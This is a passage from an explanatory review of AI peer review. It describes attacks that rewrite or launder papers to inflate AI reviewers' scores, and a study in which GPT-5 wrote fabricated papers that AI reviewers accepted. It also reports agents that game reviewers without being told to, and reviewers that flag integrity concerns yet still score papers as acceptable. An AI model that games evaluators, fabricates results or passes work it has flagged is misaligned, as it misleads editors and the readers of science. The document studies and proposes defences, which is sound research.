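The average gain was 1.21 points. Laundering a subset of the papers once with Baumann and colleagues' method gained only 0.25 to 0.33 points, so repeated feedback makes a large difference. Some of the 1.21 points may be luck, since the best-scoring version from several rounds of noisy reviews is likely to have received generous ones.

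Yang and colleagues also ran an ordinary research agent that repeatedly revised the whole paper without trying to game the reviewer. It gained 0.90 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, more than half of what the deliberate attack gained on the same papers. An agent with an AI reviewer in its revision loop could therefore end up gaming that reviewer even if its users only want a better paper.

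One of the papers proposed a measure of quality and tested it on two datasets. The AI reviewer criticized the paper for using too few datasets and scored it 3 out of 10. The revised paper used the same two datasets but described them as complementary. The reviewer then listed the datasets as a strength, repeating the paper's wording, and raised the score to 6. Three of its six original criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder, although the revision added no new evidence on any of them.

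The revisions added praise more reliably than they removed criticism. The reviewers saw more merit in the paper after 86% of the rounds, but criticized it more harshly after 32%. Even among the rounds that raised the overall score, 16% made the criticisms harsher.

When a paper had a real gap in its experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, gaming the reviewer usually stopped raising its score at around 5.0 to 5.5. The AI reviewers were apparently still responding to the evidence to some extent.

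Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Their main sample was 80 papers that ICLR 2025 or Agents4Science had rejected, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed each version eight times. The best of three kinds of rewrite raised the rating significantly for about 38% of the papers. Testing three rewrites at the 5% significance level could produce a significant rise by chance in at most 15% of papers. Where the rise was significant, it averaged 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. These averages exclude papers without a significant rise, so they are not comparable with Baumann and colleagues' 0.45.

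Papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected were the easiest to improve, with a success rate above 50%. The rate was lower on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, at 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT, perhaps because the abstract is a smaller part of a longer paper. GPT's 5% is a single paper, which is what one would expect from chance.

The gains do not appear to come from better writing. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and the new abstracts were no more fluent by a standard statistical measure. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also found that nearly all of its 12 models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, which makes it less likely that clearer prose raised the scores. However, one of the three kinds of rewrite exaggerated the paper's contributions. A human expert who compared such an abstract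 with the results might well lower the score, so the assumption that human judgments would not change is doubtful for that kind of rewrite.

Yang and Wang checked more strictly whether rewrites keep a paper's meaning. In a pilot, a model rewrote 28 whole papers, and all 28 failed the checks. Some rewrites changed how cautious a claim was, and others confused what the authors had intended to do with what they had done. Rewriting a whole paper may therefore usually change more than its style, even when the numbers stay the same.

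Yang and Wang then had the model rewrite single paragraphs of ICLR 2026 papers and kept the 3,323 rewrites that passed. With these rewrites, the scores from two small models trained to predict acceptance moved up or down by an average of only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100. Adding one blank space moved the scores about half as much. This could mean that faithful rewriting gains little and that laundering works mainly by changing what papers claim. But rewriting one paragraph is a much smaller change than rewriting a whole paper, and a model that only predicts acceptance may respond differently from one that writes a review.

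### Papers with fabricated results

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 wrote machine learning papers with made-up results and no research behind them. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, which passed if its average score reached a threshold.

Jiang and colleagues set two thresholds using 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. The stricter threshold, 7, was meant to match ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%. The looser one was 6.67, and they estimated that papers scoring at least 6.67 had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by human reviewers. With three reviewers, the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer.

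The most successful of six kinds of fabricated paper had an acceptance rate of 82% at the looser threshold, which is the best-known result, and 67% at the stricter one. The least successful kind had rates of 49% and 32%, about the same as real submissions.

The experiment had no human reviewers for comparison, so the high acceptance rates alone do not show that AI reviewers are worse than people at spotting fabrication. GPT-5 was also newer than the models that reviewed its papers. But it received no feedback from the reviewers, and an author who revised in response to their comments might have done even better.

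More worryingly, the AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Depending on the kind of paper, o3 raised such concerns in 26% to 51% of its reviews, and 26% to 52% of those reviews still gave an accepting score. The share was even higher for o4-mini (50% to 100%), but it raised concerns about fewer than one paper in ten, so its figures rest on few cases. GPT-5 decided which comments counted as integrity concerns, and some may have been mild. Even so, an editor who looked only at the scores would have missed these concerns.

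Jiang and colleagues then tried to make the reviewers more alert, using 50 real ICLR papers and 50 fabricated ones. The models checked for fabrication as part of the review in one version and as their only task in the other.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 82% | 45% | 67% |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
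| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only o3 with a full review did clearly better. It still flagged almost half of the real papers. Adding the check also raised the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%, though some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved because half of the test papers were real.

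All three reviewers predate GPT-5, so their results are a poor guide to how often current models would accept a fabricated paper. GPT-5.5, for example, found most of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in real papers, though that skill might not carry over to a careful fabrication, which can be consistent throughout. Rewriting can still raise the scores that newer models give, and GPT-5.4 was one of the reviewers that scored laundered papers higher.

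### Defences

The simplest response to the conflict between concerns and scores is a rule that connects them. Jiang and colleagues propose requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a paper with an integrity flag is accepted, and letting authors appeal. How well this works depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submissions are fabricated and that an AI reviewer performs like o3 with a full review. It would flag 41 of the fabricated papers and about 427 of the 950 genuine ones. Only about one in eleven flagged papers would be fabricated, and senior reviewers would have to examine nearly half of all submissions. A much more accurate detector would make the rule practical.

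Baumann and colleagues want conferences to attack an AI reviewer with laundered papers as well as hidden instructions before using it, and to keep a reviewer that fails out of acceptance decisions. Yang and colleagues released a benchmark for this purpose, which draws on new preprints so that the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A good test has to check both that rewriting a paper doesn't change its score and that the reviewer separates strong papers from weak ones, because a reviewer that gave every paper a 6 would pass the first check perfectly. Yang and Wang cite a 2026 benchmark called RobustReview that requires both.

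A conference also has to decide how much to reveal about its AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues argue for publishing the model version and instructions so that outsiders can look for biases. But authors could then practise on an exact copy of the reviewer. Keeping these details secret would help somewhat. Li, Zhang and colleagues optimized abstracts for one model and had another review them. The rewrites generally succeeded less often than with the original model, though the successful ones gained about as much. Yang and Wang cite a study in which two AI reviewers agreed closely on the scores of original papers (a correlation of 0.80) but much less on which papers gained from revision (0.09 to 0.42).

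Human reviewers also fall for confident writing, but Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick may work on one person and not the next. If one model reviews every submission, a successful trick can work across the whole conference. Using several models might reduce this risk, although Jiang and colleagues assume that reviewers' errors are independent when they calculate how much a panel helps. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two of the three kinds of rewrite made a model's eight ratings both higher and more consistent, so an inflated score could look more trustworthy than the original.

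AAAI's AI reviews don't include a rating, so authors have no AI score to inflate. This protects only partly against gaming, because the rewrites that Yang and colleagues tested also changed the comments. An area chair who reads that a paper fills a "fundamental gap" may not realize that the phrase echoes the paper's own claim.

A stronger defence is to base more of the review on material that rewriting cannot improve. If the reviewer reruns the analysis, a more persuasive discussion section will not change the result. Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend checking where results came from. An author could fabricate the logs and code too, but making them consistent with each other and with the paper is much harder than having a model rewrite the text.

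## Blind spots that similar models share

One AI reviewer can be fooled or can overlook a serious flaw. Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers all miss that a study has no control group, the second and third reports add nothing on that point. Correlated errors are mistakes that several reviewers make on the same papers more often than they would by chance. A shared blind spot is a kind of flaw that all of them tend to miss.

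### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Suppose *n* reviewers score a paper, and each score differs from the deserved score by an error with variance σ². The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, all the reviewers make the same error.

1. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². The first part comes from each reviewer's own error and the second from the errors that pairs of reviewers share.
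2. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and therefore its variance by *n*². The variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.
3. For *m* independent reviewers, this variance would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent reviewers that would be equally informative:

*effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
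|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number of reviewers can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every paper, such as constant leniency, because it has no variance.

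### A flaw that all three reviewers miss

When a paper has a fatal flaw, the average review score matters less than whether any reviewer notices the flaw. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases.

Now suppose that in half of cases, a common cause makes all three reviewers catch the flaw or miss it together. For example, they may all miss it because none of the models learned that a particular statistical test is invalid for small samples. In that half, all three miss the flaw 30% of the time. In the other half, their misses are independent.

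*chance that all three miss it = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 ≈ 16%*

Each reviewer is as good as before, but the whole panel misses the flaw six times as often. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because even ten would all miss it 15% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues, who tested AI reviewers on fabricated papers, assumed that the reviewers' errors were independent when they calculated their panel's reliability. In their formula, the chance of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. In their simulation of 5,000 papers, using three reviewers cut the variance of the average score to a third of one reviewer's. But their actual panel consisted of three OpenAI models. If those models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would have fallen only to two thirds.

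The formula has a more basic limit because it counts as noise only the deviation of a reviewer's score from that reviewer's own average for the paper. These deviations may well be independent between runs, but if all three models tend to overrate a well-written fabrication, averaging their scores makes the panel more consistently wrong. This problem affects Jiang and colleagues' claim that panels are reliable but not their main result, because the high acceptance rates they measured do not depend on the formula.

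### Agreement is not the same as shared error

Good reviewers should agree about good papers, so correlated scores are not evidence that reviewers make the same errors. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS scores, reviewers' private opinions are unrelated, but their scores still have a correlation of about 0.5 because the reviewers all respond to the same underlying quality.

Two AI reviewers' scores correlate about as strongly as two human reviewers' scores do. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers on ICLR 2026 papers and cite 0.48 from Agents4Science. On its own, this gives no reason to think that AI reviewers are more alike than human ones.

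The correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores is more suspicious. If both groups were judging the same quality, with independent errors, that correlation should also be about 0.5. The sample was small, but even the top of the plausible range, about 0.4, is lower than that. The AI reviewers therefore seem to share something that human reviewers do not. They could have a common bias, or they could be noticing real flaws that people overlook, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

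An answer key makes it possible to separate errors from justified agreement, but one more correction is needed. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes this chance agreement:

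*error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

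Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, since models were only slightly more alike on the harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

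Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. They calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

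Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors on the smaller leaderboard, where two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered about as much as accuracy did.

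Part of this could come from the questions. Those that strong models still get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer, or the answer key may be mistaken and good models agree because they are right. Both studies also rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, which allow only a few ways to go wrong. Two models might differ more in open-ended work like reviewing, where they can overlook a flaw, misread a table or object to something harmless.

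The same similarity can affect how a model judges another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). A judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct, so an AI reviewer may miss an AI author's honest mistakes.

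### A forecasting study and its error correlation of 0.77

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

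The figure is a poor measure of shared misjudgment, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which turn out "yes", and each gives probabilities of around 50%, with random variation of about 15 points. Both would be far too low when the answer is "yes" and far too high when it is "no", so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.92 even though their guesses are independent. The human figure is a fair comparison only if the earlier research defined errors in the same way.

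The 1.2 still fairly describes how little averaging these forecasts would help. But averaging may help so little largely because none of the models had information about the future, just as no reviewer with only a manuscript can know what the authors left out. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

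### Panels of AI judges

Several newer studies measure the effective number directly by giving panels of models a task with an answer key. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product labels for online shops.

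| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The majority vote of Kohli's nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. An editor who sees nine favourable reports could easily be overconfident.

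The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study come from different companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This result, from 2026 models, supports the earlier finding that better models are more alike. However, each judge was wrong on only about 30 of the 400 pairs, so a few mistakes in the answer key could account for much of the overlap. Kohli avoided this version of the benchmark because language models had helped to produce some of its answers. The correlation was just as high (0.60) on a second dataset, but that dataset asks which response is safer, which leaves more room for reasonable disagreement with the key.

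Adding weaker models made the panel more diverse but not always more accurate, because weaker models also make more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that more of the errors fell on pairs where one group of judges chose the same wrong response. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority decisions had become less reliable. A conference that tests a panel should therefore also count how often most of the reviewers are wrong together.

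### What AI reviewers repeat

None of these judges was reviewing a paper. The most detailed evidence on actual reviews comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who compared items from the human and AI reviews of their 82 *Nature*-family papers. Two items matched if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, the items do not match, because the criticisms differ. Pairs of items from two different AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for a human and an AI.

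The sevenfold gap is partly due to review length. If two reviewers each list four items and share two, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match (12.5%). If they each list eight and share four, only 4 of 64 pairs match (6.3%), although they still agree on half their points. Human reviewers averaged 8.8 items and AI reviewers 4.2. Multiplying each rate by the average list length gives about 0.9 matches per AI item and 0.3 per human item, so the real gap may be closer to threefold.

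GPT-5.4, a language model, decided which items matched. On a sample that people had labelled, it wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that were actually different. That is about as high as the true match rate among human reviewers, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues corrected for the error. The human figure is sensitive to this correction, but the AI figure is so much higher that a modest mistake in the correction would not close the gap. The scientists who rated the reviews also complained about the repetition in 28 of their comments.

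Kim, Yoon and colleagues also measured how much of one human reviewer's report the other reviewers covered:

| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A single AI reviewer repeats a human reviewer's criticisms about as often as a second human does. Together, three AI reviewers find fault with most of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticize, but make fewer than half of the same criticisms. An author whose human reviewers were replaced by these three models would lose much of the specific advice, but would get some criticisms that no human reviewer had made.

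*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of cancer research papers, found that different language models listed similar limitations, while experts listed different ones that complemented each other. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that AI reviewers of machine learning papers also share a tendency to say little about poor writing.

Baumann and colleagues compared the full text of reviews by using software to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording. They then calculated how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 meaning that two lists point in the same direction. For their 60 ICLR papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The AI reviewers also repeated themselves from paper to paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the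 method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

This measure reflects both style and substance, so two reviews that raise different problems in the same format can look alike. Similar phrasing probably does not explain all of the similarity, because the gap within papers grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions. But those sections also contain stock wording, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues' item-by-item comparison is better evidence that AI reviewers make the same criticisms.

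### How much comes from a common prompt

In both studies, the AI reviewers shared a prompt as well as similar training. Kim, Yoon and colleagues gave all three models the same instructions, six criteria and limit of five items. Baumann and colleagues also used a single prompt, which they list as a limitation. The human reviewers chose for themselves what to look for, and journal editors often pick reviewers for their different expertise. Some of the difference between the human and AI reviewers may therefore come from how the researchers set up the AI reviewers.

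In Baumann and colleagues' data, reviews of different papers by the same model were more alike than human reviews, but most of this extra similarity seems to disappear when the prompt and model vary. In the controlled experiment, the similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, against 0.470 for human reviews. Among real ICLR reviews, AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, barely more than the 0.467 for all other reviews. The people who submitted these AI-generated reviews had presumably used many different prompts and models. This evidence is tentative because people may have edited the real reviews. The experiment also compared reviews by one model at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

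The judging studies suggest that prompts matter little. When Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the possible answers, the effective number of judges among nine models stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. But all nine models received the same prompt each time, so these results don't show whether giving them different prompts would make their errors differ. Hossain and colleagues' panel of small models does test this, because each model judged with two kinds of prompt. Judges with the same kind of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different kinds. In *SynthAVE*, too, a new prompt added much less than a model from a new family.

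These results may not carry over to peer review. A judge choosing between two answers will consider both regardless of the prompt, but a reviewer can only report a problem it has looked for. Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught more planted errors when given a short prompt naming four kinds of error. Two reviewers would probably repeat each other less if one were told to check the citations and the other the proofs. A direct test would have several models review the same papers, both with a shared prompt and with different prompts, and compare how often they miss the same flaws.

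### Have researchers measured shared misses?

Reviewers that repeat each other's criticisms waste an author's time, but missing the same errors is more dangerous because it lets a bad paper through without warning. Reviewers that make the same criticisms don't necessarily miss the same errors. For example, three reviewers could all complain about the same missing comparison but overlook different errors.

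The closest evidence is how often the AI reviewers missed human criticisms that the scientists rated correct, important and well supported. On average, one AI reviewer missed 63.7% of these, and all three missed 40.8%. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only 0.637 × 0.637 × 0.637 ≈ 26%. In the model of the missed flaw above, the reviewers would have to share a draw about 40% of the time to produce the observed 40.8%. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.4, and the three would be worth about 1.7 independent reviewers.

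This is a rough estimate, and the overlap due to similar training could be much smaller. Some criticisms are harder to think of than others, so even very different reviewers miss the same ones. The AI reviewers were also limited to five items, so they may have noticed some of these problems and left them out. A comparable figure for three human reviewers would show how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

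Planted errors are better suited to this question, because researchers can count how many the whole panel missed. Zubeldia and colleagues' study and Alharbi's both use them, as does *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark that inserts errors into papers automatically. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 22% of the errors. If the two weaker models found only errors that GPT-5.5 also found, all three would miss 40%. The individual rates are consistent with either case, so researchers need to count the errors that all three missed to tell whether the weaker models catch any that GPT-5.5 doesn't.

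Models with different training can still share a blind spot if they lack the same information. All three models missed most of the citation errors in these papers, probably because they had not read the cited work. Giving one model the cited work to read would probably have helped much more than adding a fourth model without access to it.

### Do human reviewers share biases too?

Defenders of AI review can reply that people have blind spots too. Human reviewers may favour famous institutions or fashionable topics, and a whole field can accept a faulty method for years, so three human reviewers could all approve the same mistake. AI models may have learned their biases from people. Spiro compared which topics led human forecasters and AI models to overestimate or underestimate events, and found that the human pattern from before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87).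 The comparison covered only five topics, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Baumann and colleagues answer that human reviewers make different mistakes because they have different training and interests, so the mistakes partly cancel when an area chair combines the reports. Models that learned from similar data are likely to share mistakes, which remain after averaging their reviews.

The evidence mostly supports this answer but does not establish how large the difference is. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so any mistake that most people share counted as correct, which makes human errors look more independent than they are. The small overlap between human reviews is also ambiguous, because reviewers who each find only a few of a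 paper's problems will seldom repeat each other. This overlap shows that a second human reviewer usually adds something new, but not that three of them would catch a particular serious flaw.

Errors that vary between reviewers also do less harm when authors can resubmit. A paper that one set of human reviewers wrongly rejects may get a fairer reading at the next conference, but if every conference uses similar models, it may get the same verdict each time. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this problem for job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its own randomly chosen model ranked highest, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some applicants may have deserved to be turned down everywhere, so some of these rejections may not be errors. A flawed paper would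 likewise not need to get lucky with new reviewers if similar models overlooked its flaw at every conference.

A developer who discovers a shared error may be able to correct it for every paper at once. Until then, the best protection is to combine different kinds of reviewers. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' data, an AI reviewer repeated a human's criticisms barely more often than another human did, so replacing one of three human reviewers with a model would reduce diversity only slightly, while replacing all three would reduce it much more.

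## Panels, debates and editors made of AI agents

A panel's value depends on how different its reviewers are and how it combines their reviews. There are four basic arrangements, and many systems mix them. An AI editor is a model that does the area chair's job.

| Arrangement | Who reads what | Who decides | What it should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviews | Each critic reads only the paper | A formula that averages scores or counts votes | Less random error |
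| Assigned roles | Each critic reads the paper with its own instructions, such as "check the theory" | A formula or an editor | Attention to more kinds of flaw |
| Debate | Opposed agents read the paper and answer each other | A judge who follows the exchange | A test of each criticism against a reply |
| AI editor | One more model reads all the reviews, and usually the paper | The editor | Judgment about which criticisms matter |

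Keeping the critics apart has a less obvious benefit, which is that the overlap between their reviews gives a rough idea of how much they missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers, A, B and C, nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Among the accepted papers that C did not nominate, A alone picked 30, B alone picked 30, and both picked 6. So among the papers B found, A missed five for every one it caught. If A does equally badly on the papers B missed, where it caught 30, then

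*acceptable papers that all three missed ≈ 30 × 30 / 6 = 150*

The real number is higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, so 150 is a minimum and this panel finds at most 44% of the acceptable papers.

### Assigned roles in ReviewerToo

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) combines assigned roles with an AI editor. A search agent first summarizes the related literature. Reviewers with different personas read the paper and the summary, and each writes a review. The "theorist" focuses on formal arguments, the "empiricist" on experiments and the "pedagogical" reviewer on clarity, while other personas are simply harsh or generous. An author agent answers the reviews in a single rebuttal, and the reviewers may respond once. The editor then reads everything, checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and the literature summary, and makes a decision on the paper.

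Sahu and colleagues tested the system on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, using the language model gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how often each reviewer or combination agreed with ICLR on whether to accept a paper.

| Reviewer or combination | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Neutral reviewer | 70.6% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Harsh reviewer | 53.6% |
| Generous reviewer | 46.8% |
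| Average of all personas | 64.8% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| AI editor reading all reviews | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

The vote beat every persona in the table, but the average did worse than most of the moderate personas. A likely reason is that an extreme reviewer can shift an average a lot but has only one vote. Gemini's generous scores had a similar effect on the averages at Agents4Science. Giving more weight to confident reviewers may not help either. The three AI reviewers in the blog post *can ai replace human paper reviewers* reported maximum confidence in all 751 of their reviews.

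The AI editor did better still, but not necessarily because it was good at weighing reviews, since it also checked facts and the vote did not. Its accuracy depended heavily on which reviews it read. It reached 74.8% with the theorist, empiricist and pedagogical reviews, fell to 61.2% when Sahu and colleagues added the "base" personas (apparently the harsh, generous and neutral ones), and reached 81.8% only with the full set.

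These accuracies would probably be lower at a real conference. ICLR had picked about two-thirds of the sample's accepted papers for talks or spotlights, compared with 16% of all the papers it accepted, so the sample had unusually few borderline acceptances. About half the sampled papers had been accepted, while ICLR accepted 32% of all submissions. At that rate, the theorist's error rates imply an accuracy of about 71%, compared with 68% for rejecting every paper. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that, at the real acceptance rate, only one of the AI review methods it tested agreed with ICLR's decisions more often than rejecting everything would, and by just 0.3 percentage points.

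### When critics read each other

When critics can read each other's reviews, a later critic may copy an earlier one, which increases agreement without adding evidence.

Suppose three AI reviewers assess a paper on predicting crop yields from satellite images, and the conference accepts papers that average at least 6. Reviewer A gives it an 8 and writes confidently that the experiments are thorough. B has noticed that the experiments cover only one region and would give it 4.5. C thinks the comparison with older methods is weak and would give it 5. If they review separately, the paper averages 5.8 and two of the three want to reject it.

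Now suppose they review in turn, and each one posts the midpoint between its own score and the average of the scores already posted.

| Reviewer | Own score | Average of earlier posts | Posted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | none | 8.0 |
| B | 4.5 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| C | 5.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

All three scores are now above 6, and the paper is accepted with an average of 6.8. If C had gone first and A last, the same three opinions of the same paper would have led to posted scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 6.4, and the conference would have rejected the paper. In the first case, an editor who saw only the posted scores would think that three reviewers had each found the paper good enough.

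In the example, B's only reason to raise its score is A's tone. If A had run the method on data from five other regions and shown the results, B would be right to raise it.

Copying also makes the estimate of missed papers too low. Suppose reviewers A and B from the screening example each adopt half of the 30 papers that only the other had picked. Each now has 15 papers that the other lacks, and they have 36 in common. The formula then gives 15 × 15 / 36 ≈ 6 missed papers instead of 150, even though the panel has found no additional papers.

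Experiments suggest that language models conform in this way. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a preprint in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not match human ratings any better. Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

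*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments that point the same way. In one, by Qu and colleagues, models answered questions after seeing answers from simulated peers. The peers misled models that started with the right answer much more easily than they corrected models that started with a wrong one. In another, by Hu and Qu, a panel voting on whether content was unsafe saw the same wrong cues from peers and flagged every harmless item. Neither experiment involved reviewing papers, where a critic has more material of its own to weigh against its peers' views.

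A shared AI critique may anchor people's ratings too. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of an ICLR paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so it can't establish that the critique caused the closer ratings.

A simple precaution is to collect every review before any critic reads another's, and to accept a later change only if the critic gives a reason that someone can check. When reviews conflict, adding evidence is safer than adding discussion. For example, Zubeldia and colleagues used AI judges to grade reviews. The judges first voted without the paper, and a later round for escalated cases attached the PDF.

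### Debate between opposed agents

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents defend opposite answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

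In a debate about a 40-page proof that the judge could never check alone, one agent claims that the proof is correct, and the other claims that it fails at a particular lemma. The defender has to justify the lemma, and the critic picks out the weakest step of that justification. They repeat this until they are arguing about a single line, which is all the judge has to check.

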